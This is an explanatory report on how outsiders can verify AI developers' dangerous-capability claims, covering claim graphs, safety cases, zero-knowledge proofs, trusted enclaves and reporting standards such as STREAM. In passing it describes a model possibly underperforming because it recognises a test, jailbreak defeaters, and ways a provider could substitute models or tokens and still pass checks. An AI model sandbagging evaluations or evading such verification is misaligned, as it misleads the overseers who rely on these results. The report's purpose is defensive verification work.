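The claim looks sound at first. The novices succeeded 15 percent of the time with Heron 2 and 10 percent without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 17 points, entirely below the threshold of 20.

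A month later, Northgate discovers that many people in the web-search group had used a search engine with Heron 2 built in, so the comparison was partly between Heron 2 and itself. This would make the uplift look too small. Northgate publishes a withdrawal notice, W1, that challenges R2. Software follows the "supports" links from R2 to S2 and from S2 to C1, and marks both S2 and C1 as challenged. It also finds that no valid test result now supports S2. S1 keeps its status because no path leads to it from R2. If a hospital had published its decision to use Heron 2 as a linked claim citing C1, the warning would reach the hospital too.

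The software should not infer that Heron 2 has reached T1, because withdrawing R2 only removes evidence that the model is below that threshold.

Northgate then repeats the trial with a proper control group, and 15 of 60 novices succeed with Heron 2 and 5 of 60 with web search. The new result, R3, replaces R2. The difference is about 17 points, which is still below 20, but the confidence interval now runs from about 4 to 30. It would be a mistake to restore S2 automatically just because it has a test result again. Someone has to read R3 and decide whether it still supports the statement.

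J1 requires human judgement whatever the tests show. Suppose another tester fine-tunes Heron 2 and raises its benchmark score to 63 percent, above the specialists' average. The tester publishes this as X1, a challenge to the view that Northgate's elicitation was sufficient. Software can propagate the challenge to C1, but it can't determine whether a real attacker could fine-tune the model or how much effort is enough. The graph does record who made that judgement and its exact wording, so critics can link to it.

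The graph would also keep disagreement visible. The chemistry experts who disagreed about Mythos 5.1, for example, would get separate nodes, two challenging the claim that the model stays below CB-2 and one supporting it. The graph would have no rule for weighing these nodes, and counting links would be a poor substitute.

### Safety cases and their notations

Engineers in other industries have made arguments of this kind for decades. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that it has since spread to fields such as car manufacturing and health care.

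Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. The most widely used notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* follows, and Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which Kelly developed in 1998. In GSN, C1 would be the top goal, S1 and S2 would be sub-goals, and R1 would be a "solution", meaning a pointer to evidence. Separate boxes hold assumptions, context and the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that the Object Management Group, a standards body, has published a machine-readable model that can represent both notations. The model is meant to let different tools exchange the same case, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that GSN diagrams align with the model.

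Software needs rules to reason about a diagram, even one it can read. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into subject-predicate-object statements with 58 logical rules. If an assumption is invalid, the rules make every element that depends on it invalid as well. Validity does not spread automatically in this way, which is the behaviour needed for the repeated trial of Heron 2. The standard also has "defeaters", goals or pieces of evidence that challenge another part of the case. A defeater can mark an element as in doubt, which prompts the developer to check it, or as defeated, which means that all connected parts need revision. This distinction is useful because anyone can publish a challenge, and a frivolous one should not defeat a claim before someone has reviewed it.

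Momcilovic and colleagues also supply a library of reusable queries. An engineer might use these to find goals that lack supporting evidence, or everything affected by a defeater called "Jailbreak", meaning a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. They illustrate the system with a case about how well large language models withstand attacks.

Good notation does not guarantee a good argument. Feakins and colleagues found that one claim in the cyber template, that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The Heron 2 graph would have the same gap if R1 pointed directly to C1. The software would accept the link, but the graph would not show the inferences from a benchmark score to a claim about novices.

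They also object that safety cases for AI concentrate on tests run just before release. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests only partly on tests, because its safety comes from careful decisions engineers made throughout its development. For AI, those decisions might include changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Example Lab could add a node recording that it had removed texts about the procedure from Heron 2's training data. That would give C1 some support that did not depend on Northgate's tests, although someone would still have to check that the removal had worked.

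Another danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, a critic from AI alignment research who doubts that safety cases are useful for frontier AI and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement is partly about timing. A case that a developer starts after choosing a release date is much more likely to become paper safety than one that shaped the choice of tests.

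*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases from their safety frameworks, though cases for future systems will probably require research breakthroughs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks. But the worked arguments for frontier AI that Feakins and colleagues discuss are theoretical "sketches" and "templates", and Anthropic's CB-2 argument for Mythos 5.1 is in prose. It is unclear whether any developer has published a dangerous-capability claim about a released model as linked data or in a machine-readable safety-case notation.

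### What happened when scientists formalised their claims

The best test of whether people can write linked claims comes from science publishing. *Nanopublication-based semantic publishing and reviewing* reports a field study in which researchers published claims as nanopublications in a March 2022 special issue of the journal *Data Science*. The organisers invited people with experience of RDF or similar technology. Twenty replied and 18 took part, producing 15 submissions. Each submission translated a claim from an existing paper, and in seven cases the paper was the participant's own.

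Participants fitted their claim into a pattern with five slots: a context, a subject, a qualifier, a relation and an object. In one earlier example, the context is a cell in the lining of a rat's brain blood vessels, and the claim is that transient oxidative stress (subject) generally (qualifier) affects (relation) the expression of a protein called Pgp (object). "Generally" is formally defined here as "in at least 90 percent of cases". The original article gave no such figure, so the researchers who formalised the claim had to guess.

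All 18 participants finished, and the organisers, who were also the editors, accepted all 15 submissions. Reviews, replies and decisions were nanopublications too. The submissions received 119 review comments on the claims and 46 on the definitions of new terms. On a scale where 5 means very easy, participants rated the idea of such a paper 4.32, filling in the pattern around 3, and the tool for browsing submissions 2.76. Existing vocabularies often lacked the terms participants needed, and 26 of the 44 concepts in the final claims were new. Participants were interested in publishing more claims this way, but considered it very important that website visitors could read an ordinary version.

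This shows that trained people can do the work with a lot of help. The organisers held 24 individual sessions between May and December 2021, and several participants still found the process harder than they had expected. An AI developer could provide similar training for the few claims in a model report that matter most, so the effort alone is not a strong reason against trying.

The study provides less evidence about rule-out claims. "Heron 2 stays below T1", for example, is both negative and numerical, but only one of the 15 claims in the study was negative (that relative neocortex size never affects the size of social groups), and none used the pattern's relations for comparing numbers.

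The reviews also showed how a formal pattern requires writers to make a choice they can avoid in prose. One reviewer suggested replacing a relation with a causal one, "contributes to". The author refused because the original paper seemed to show only a correlation. In prose, the author could have written that the two things were "linked" without saying whether one caused the other.

### Can a formal claim keep its qualifications?

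Scientists almost always hedge their claims and write them in ordinary language, which Clark and colleagues considered a serious problem for any system that accepts only formal statements. Earlier attempts to have authors supply formal summaries of their papers had faltered because authors gain by publishing a claim but have little reason to formalise it as well. A developer has even less reason to formalise a claim about its own product if doing so makes the claim easier to attack.

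*Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues, 2013) proposed letting a nanopublication's assertion be a plain English sentence. The sentence gets its own identifier, made up of a standard prefix and the sentence's words, and other claims can link to it as they would to a formal assertion. Someone can add a full or partial formal version later. To be useful on its own, the sentence must express a single thought and make sense out of context. It must also leave out how certain the claim is and how it was discovered, which belong in the provenance.

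In a test, 16 biomedical scientists who had never seen these rules rewrote five short passages from abstracts. They wrote 163 sentences, averaging about 90 seconds per sentence, including the time spent learning the method. About 70 percent of the sentences followed every rule and represented the original accurately. The most common mistake, in 15 percent of sentences, was breaking the rule on certainty and discovery.

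So a claim does not have to be fully formal before software can link it, and ordinary scientists can write one quickly. The rules handle uncertainty less well. They would move the "some uncertainty" in Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 to a separate field, so a program that copied only the sentence would drop the hedge. People also drop hedges when they repeat claims from prose, but storing the hedge separately makes the mistake easier. Kuhn and colleagues had no concrete scheme for recording uncertainty, only a candidate from other researchers. For a dangerous-capability claim, software should not display the sentence without its confidence level, and conditions such as the model version should be in the sentence itself.

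### Keeping approval and wording together

A claim can also lose its qualifications on the way to publication. Suppose Example Lab's head of safety approves C1, and an editor shortens it to "Heron 2 cannot help novices" on the company's website. The evidence and approval are genuine, but they apply to C1, not to the shortened version. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this "silent epistemic promotion" in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*. They designed a protocol, PAC-2026, to prevent it in AI-assisted publications of any kind.

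Before a particular version can appear, the protocol checks six things:

- the evidence for the claim
- the runs and files behind the analysis
- the disclosure of what the publisher did and did not measure
- a person's approval of this exact version
- the match between the approved record and the page that readers see
- the history of challenges, corrections and withdrawals

Each check ends in a pass, a specific counterexample or a finding that nobody can verify the point. Publication requires a pass on every check. The editor's change to C1 would create a new version, so the old approval would no longer count. If Example Lab had run no uplift trial, it could enter "not measured" and pass the disclosure check, but that entry could never serve as evidence of low uplift. After publication, the history records each challenge or withdrawal without overwriting earlier entries.

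Tiltack and colleagues checked the design with ten computer models. The models covered 110,764 distinct states that obeyed the rules, and 76 deliberately unsafe configurations failed in the ways the researchers expected. This is evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but not that publishers would adopt them or that readers would benefit. PAC-2026 is a research proposal that has not yet been independently implemented or tested in the field.

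Tiltack and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can confirm that every required item is present but cannot discover an undisclosed dependency. If Example Lab had run a second uplift trial with a worse result and never mentioned it, C1 could still pass all six checks.

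## What software can check, and how a score can be proved authentic

Software can check much about a published result, but it cannot find a trial that nobody disclosed. A trustworthy result has five properties, listed here from easiest to hardest to verify. The example is Heron 2's score of 62 percent on Northgate's laboratory safety quiz.

A record is well formed if it matches the schema. Checking this requires only the file and the schema, so a record of a quiz that nobody ran could pass.

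A record is consistent if its links lead to real documents and its numbers agree. Software can check this with access to the linked files and a few rules of arithmetic. With 155 right answers out of 250, for example, the score must be 0.62 and the standard error √(0.62 × 0.38 / 250), or about 0.031. This check would catch an employee who typed 0.82 by mistake, but not one who reported 0.82 deliberately and changed the number of right answers to 205 and the standard error to 0.024 to match.

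The total should also follow from the item-level data. Software needs the companion file and the scoring rule to check this, and with the answer key it can also regrade every answer. That would expose the false 82 percent, because only 155 answers in the file are correct. But if the answers came from Heron 1, an older model, the claim that Heron 2 scored 62 percent would be false even though the total would still be right.

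A score is authentic if the named model produced it. A laboratory might secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would be more tempted to substitute a weaker model, since a low score looks safer. Checking authenticity requires an attestation, a signed or mathematical proof that ties the answers to a particular set of weights. An authentic score can still lead to a false claim. If the tester cut off every answer after 20 tokens, Heron 2 could score 5 percent even if it knew a lot about laboratory safety.

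The hardest property to verify is that the test measures what is claimed and that no relevant result is missing. Specialists have to judge the test, and checking for missing results requires a list of every run the tester started. Software can help compare that list with the published results, but it cannot decide whether quiz results are relevant to real laboratory work. A false claim could pass this check too. Reviewers might reasonably accept a complete set of tests as evidence that Heron 2 is safe, but an attacker might later find a way of prompting it that nobody had considered.

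### Hashes and signatures

Batzner and colleagues matched questions by their hashes. A hash can also identify a whole file, because in practice nobody can construct two different files that share one. If Example Lab publishes the hash of Heron 2's weights, anyone who later receives weights can check whether they are the same file. A tester can also publish the hash of a test plan before a run, to prove later that nobody changed the plan.

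The hash does not prove that the file is correctly labelled. Example Lab could publish the hash of Heron 1 as the hash of Heron 2. This is why Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, advises customers to get a model's identifier from a trusted party and not just from the service they are checking. A hash also identifies a file rather than a model's behaviour, so a copy of Heron 2 with its weights rounded to fewer digits might answer almost identically but would have a completely different hash.

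To sign a record digitally, Northgate uses a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Unless someone stole the key, this shows who issued the record, but it does not show that the score is right. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on verifying commercial AI services, makes the same objection to signed receipts, because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

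Readers therefore need evidence about the run that doesn't depend on trusting the tester. Zero-knowledge proofs provide this evidence mathematically, while trusted hardware uses a chip to produce it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond that. For an evaluation, the statement would be that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives certain answers to certain questions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out the procedure for many kinds of model:

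1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations, and commits to the weights *W* by publishing their hash, *H(W)*. The setup also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way and saves each question *x* with the model's answer *f(x)*.
3. For each question, the developer generates a proof that a model with the hash *H(W)* turns *x* into *f(x)*. The question is public, but the weights stay secret.
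4. The developer publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can check them with the public key and confirm that every proof refers to the same hash.

A computation can be checked without repeating it. Take matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. A checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A(Br)* with *Cr*. If *C* contains even one wrong entry, the two results will almost certainly differ. If each table has 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications, while computing *AB* in the standard way takes 125 billion. Proof systems extend random checks of this kind to the whole computation and add cryptography to hide the weights. The random numbers come from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer cannot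 simply choose convenient ones.

South and colleagues also had to decide how much of the test to reveal. If the developer publishes every answer with its proof, readers can look for problems that don't show in the total score, such as higher error rates for one group of people. But competitors could train a copycat model on the answers. The developer can instead publish a further proof that covers only the total, which keeps the answers private but leaves readers unable to look for those problems.

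The demonstrations in 2024 used small models, including nanoGPT, a reproduction of the early language model GPT-2. Each token a language model generates needs its own proof, so proving long answers took a lot of computation. South and colleagues suggested giving users the answer immediately and producing the proof later, because the developer can save what the proof requires with very little overhead.

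### What a proof costs now

Proving inference by larger models remained slow for some time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method checks only randomly chosen parts of the computation. It takes milliseconds, but the proof must include the weights for those parts.

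In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, which is about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

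*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month, which produces proofs for longer texts but does not hide the model's weights. An attacker could work out the weights from about 19,000 proofs, so the system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
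| Speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Cost relative to ordinary computation | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |

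The relative overheads are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used program for running models, while Solberg measured Sable against his own software.

These speeds are already good enough for some benchmarks. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one generated token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a letter from A to D. If each of MMLU's 14,042 questions filled a 1,024-token window, proving the whole test would take about a day and a half on one H100. Checking all the proofs one by one would take almost three days, so a sceptical reader would probably check a random sample. A regulator can wait that long for a safety result. The limit on length is a more serious obstacle, because an AI agent working on a cyberattack can easily produce a transcript of more than 1,024 tokens.

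Another difficulty is that both systems prove something slightly different from what a company normally runs. Language models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable first convert the model into a version that uses only integers. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from a conventional floating-point system, and Ticong reports that every reply contained at least one token that differed from the integer model's first choice.

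Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions in a sample of text. Its MMLU score fell from 83.2 to 81.8 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, fell from 88.6 to 88.0. The integer version of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original. A drop of one or two points would rarely change a safety decision, but a developer making a rule-out claim should either serve the integer version or show that the two versions perform alike on the dangerous task.

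Song proposes proving the original floating-point computation instead, by checking random samples of it and allowing for rounding. The default settings can detect a provider that answers with a cheaper model, but they also let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass the check. That limit is far too high for an evaluation, where replacing a few answer letters changes the score. Song's strictest listed setting lowers the limit to one token in ten and costs 6.6 times as much, but replacing a tenth of the answers could still move a score by up to ten points.

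Anyone relying on a proof also has to trust the software that checks it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. Help Net Security reports that this soundness proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. FlashProve has two checking programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and they gave the same result on every test proof. UA.News reports that there are no plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or elsewhere.

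### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else running on it. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement about the software it has loaded. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) describes three checks the recipient makes: the signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash of the loaded software must match a version the recipient trusts, and the statement must include a fresh number from the recipient, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement.

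Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
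3. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the scoring program from interfering with the rest of the system.
4. The enclave releases only the total score, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model, another enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Otherwise, the user receives a signed answer linked to the audit score.

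Outsiders can verify the result without seeing the questions, although a regulator sees them and agrees to the test beforehand. FlashProve and the design by South and colleagues require the person checking a proof to know the question. Enclaves are therefore better for tests whose questions must stay secret.

The secrecy also means that outsiders receive no item-level data. HELM mistakenly reported a zero for Pythia because the software discarded the model's answers, and an enclave would still have given that score a valid signature. The auditor could reduce this risk by having the scoring program count blank answers, refusals and errors and include the counts in the signed result.

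The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, and it also did worse at summarising texts. In a toxicity test, the two versions gave toxic replies at similar rates, 2.4 and 2.6 percent.

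The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, while the graphics processor generated 202. Nearly all the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, which generated 2.04 tokens per second without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but this figure appears to be for the ordinary processor without the enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. They expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times. Such chips existed when they wrote, but could not combine several processors into one enclave, which the largest models would need.

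The main objection to attestation is that readers have to trust the hardware company. Song argues that it only moves trust to the manufacturer's keys, firmware and defences against side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal secrets. It also ties the evaluation to particular chips, which Song notes do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Schnabl and colleagues themselves cite successful attacks on enclaves, but reply that users can stop accepting statements from affected software once someone discovers a flaw. They also suggest repeating the test on hardware from several companies, so readers can rely on whichever company they trust. Repeating the test makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also makes leaks more likely, because a single broken enclave could expose the model or the questions.

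For most evaluations, trusting a chip company is still better than trusting the developer, because the chip company usually has less to gain from a particular score. This is less true when the two have close business ties or when a government might pressure the chip company.

### Is the tested model the deployed model?

An attested score applies to one set of weights, but users want to know whether those weights produced the answers they receive. The developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof of this to every answer, but that would take a lot of computation. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the developer to prove only some answers. Suppose a developer secretly uses another model for a fraction *q* of its answers, and users challenge *n* answers at random. The chance that they catch at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5 percent, 60 challenges give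 users about a 95 percent chance of catching a substitution. Users have to issue the challenges after they receive the answers, because otherwise the developer could use the right model only when someone is checking.

This works less well for dangerous capabilities, because developers often deliberately test a different model from the one they release. Anthropic, for example, ran many of its tests on a helpful-only version of its model, which has different weights, so its hash would not match the released model's. One attestation could prove how the helpful-only version performed, and another could prove which model the public is using, but neither would show that the released model is no more capable than the one tested.

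Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses a model and signs a statement linking the original weights to the compressed ones. They suggest extending this to fine-tuning, which would let a developer prove that it made the released model from the helpful-only version using a stated procedure. Someone would still have to judge whether the procedure could have added a dangerous ability.

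### An authentic but misleading report

Proving that a score is authentic does not prove that the test measures what the claim says (validity) or that no relevant result is missing (completeness). Suppose Example Lab wants to claim that Heron 2 knows less than a specialist about a restricted laboratory procedure. Specialists average 58 percent on a multiple-choice benchmark. Heron 2 scores 66 percent when it can use tools and reason at length, but 41 percent when it has no tools and only one token for its answer.

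Example Lab publishes only the second result. The record is well formed and consistent, the total follows from the item-level data, and a zero-knowledge proof accompanies every answer. Users can confirm that the public version has the same weights. The company can also reasonably say that it chose this test because one-token answers are the easiest to prove. But the claim is false. A careful reader might notice the restrictive settings and question the test's validity, but could not tell from the record that the company had also obtained a score of 66 percent.

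Northgate might publish both results in an ordinary PDF, with the settings and an explanation of why an attacker would use tools. Readers would have no proof that Heron 2 produced the answers. But if Northgate is honest, its unsigned PDF would give them a more accurate picture of the danger than Example Lab's fully attested report.

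## Whether structured reporting helps outsiders verify dangerous-capability claims

Example Lab's attested report on Heron 2 misled readers because the company left out the run in which the model could use tools. Outsiders can only catch such an omission in a real report by working from what the developer discloses, which is especially difficult when the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

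A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, and the testers may not know it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which the version with safety measures outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. The extra training that stopped the second version from refusing may have made it worse at the tasks. A model may also underperform because it recognises a test, a possibility listed among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

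The questions in a dangerous-capability test are the best evidence of what it measures, but hazardous questions have to stay secret. Even someone who had every question and score could not simply calculate whether a model is dangerous, because that conclusion requires judgment. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards. Another company might have looked at the same scores and ruled it out.

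The argument that structured reporting would help has four premises:

1. Outsiders fail to verify these claims mainly because reports leave out information they need.
2. A format would get developers to state that information.
3. Once stated, the information would be enough to expose a wrong claim.
4. Someone with the right expertise would read it.

If any of these is false, a better format could make reports tidier without making their claims easier to check.

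### What a complete report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 after comments from 23 outside experts, sets out what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. All the information must be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The standard is a checklist designed for prose reports, but many of the answers would fit in the fields of an evaluation record.

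Under threat relevance, the developer explains how the test relates to a real danger by describing who the attacker is, how they might misuse the model and which of its abilities would help them. The developer also states which scores would rule that ability in or out, and whether it chose them before or after the run. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates average 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because the questions are easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60 percent proves little, and the model needs further testing. The developer should also include a sample question and answer, with any hazardous words removed, and say whether the sample is typical.

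Nine criteria cover test construction and grading, and some apply only to human graders or only to grader models. The developer should give the number of questions and the answer format, and say who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people graded the answers, the developer should say whether they knew which answers came from a model and how often they agreed with each other. If a model did the grading, the developer should name the model and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts.

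For elicitation, the developer reports which model version it tested, how that version differs from the released one, which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to bypass them. It also describes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time and token limits, and any fine-tuning. STREAM cites Adler's point that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than a description of the data and methods.

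The performance criteria cover the average and highest scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions. In another invented example, a model called Apex 2.7 averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions. With better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, it averages 52.6 percent. When the testers also allow more computation and keep the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7 percent. Elsewhere in the standard, an invented group of experts averages 62 percent. If all these figures came from the same test, the first score alone would seem to support a rule-out claim, but the full set would undermine it.

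A reader also needs something to compare the score with, preferably human experts' scores. The developer states how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and whether their version of the test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer explains why and offers another comparison.

The last group, on interpretation, can apply to the report as a whole. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, links it to the evidence, and says what results would have led to a different conclusion. It also predicts how capable models will be in the near future, states how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and describes any notable disagreement about their meaning.

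STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a poor test by describing it clearly enough for readers to see its faults.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports with the standard. OpenAI's report on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) all came out before the standard existed.

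For most tests, two of the three researchers graded every criterion independently and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. Only one researcher did the initial grading of the Gemini report. The researchers sent the results to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

| Model report | Applicable criteria met at least in part |
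|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | at most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 5 of 19 for any test |

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic left out different details. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots problems in virology experiments. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no labelled confidence intervals. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted were fully or partly met in at least one report, and eight of those were fully met in at least one.

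No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These are among the details readers most need to judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

The three researchers also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. This matters more for the totals than for the main omissions, since anyone can check whether a report contains a sample question. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the companies were not typical. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship models.

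The grades describe practice in spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Later reports are mixed. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro often mentions a test without giving the result, and that Anthropic's much longer report on Opus 4.5 does so several times. In *GPT 5.5*, from 2026, thezvi found OpenAI's report on that model thin compared with Anthropic's. But OpenAI has also published a table for its GPT-Rosalind 5.5 model that software could easily read, stating what each biology test measures and, for many of them, the answer format.

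Good evidence therefore supports the premise that reports leave out important information. But omissions explain only part of the difficulty of verifying these claims, because outsiders would still lack access to the model even if reports were complete.

### Would a template fill the gaps?

STREAM points to other fields that have benefited from reporting standards, including medicine, where CONSORT lists what researchers should include in a clinical trial report. The comparison makes it plausible that a template would improve model reports, but doesn't show by how much. The study by Reed and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the companies had not seen the standard when they wrote the reports.

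A randomised trial could directly measure the effect of a reporting template. Researchers could give the template to a random half of a group of report writers and ask reviewers to grade all the reports without knowing who had used it. They should also measure whether reviewers find more mistakes, because a longer and more complete report can still contain an error that is hard to spot. To do this, they could plant the same error in every report, such as a human baseline from an easier version of the test, and count how many reviewers notice it.

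The omissions in the 2025 reports suggest that a template would work best for details that developers overlook. If one company publishes its confidence intervals and another publishes its human baseline for much the same test, neither detail is too dangerous or too expensive to disclose. Each company more likely left out the other detail because nobody thought to include it. Developers write these reports under commercial deadlines, often across several teams, and STREAM suggests that many of its criteria need only a few sentences. Writers would notice a blank field, and anyone collecting the records could count how many were still blank.

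Other omissions are probably deliberate. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details that would help attackers or have commercial value. Stating in advance what would change a conclusion is also difficult, because companies often weigh all the evidence together and don't want to be bound by a single score. Anthropic seems to have moved further in this direction. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on thresholds that a test can rule in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

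Reed and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer publishes examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, but remains free to change its interpretation. These examples would fit well in a structured record, where software could flag a conflict if the actual results matched them and the developer still made a rule-out claim. The developer would then have to explain the conflict.

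A completed field can also be wrong. Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and six days later corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The test did not concern chemical or biological weapons, but a similar error in a claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability would mislead readers about how hard the testers had tried to elicit it. Comparing the description with the log of the run could have caught the mistake, but schema validation would not have.

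### When more detail changes the reading

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. A reader could see that the new model was better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the expert scores, which the researchers found without special access, considerably change how a reader would interpret Gemini's results.

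The report on o3 was harder to correct. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. It scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models.

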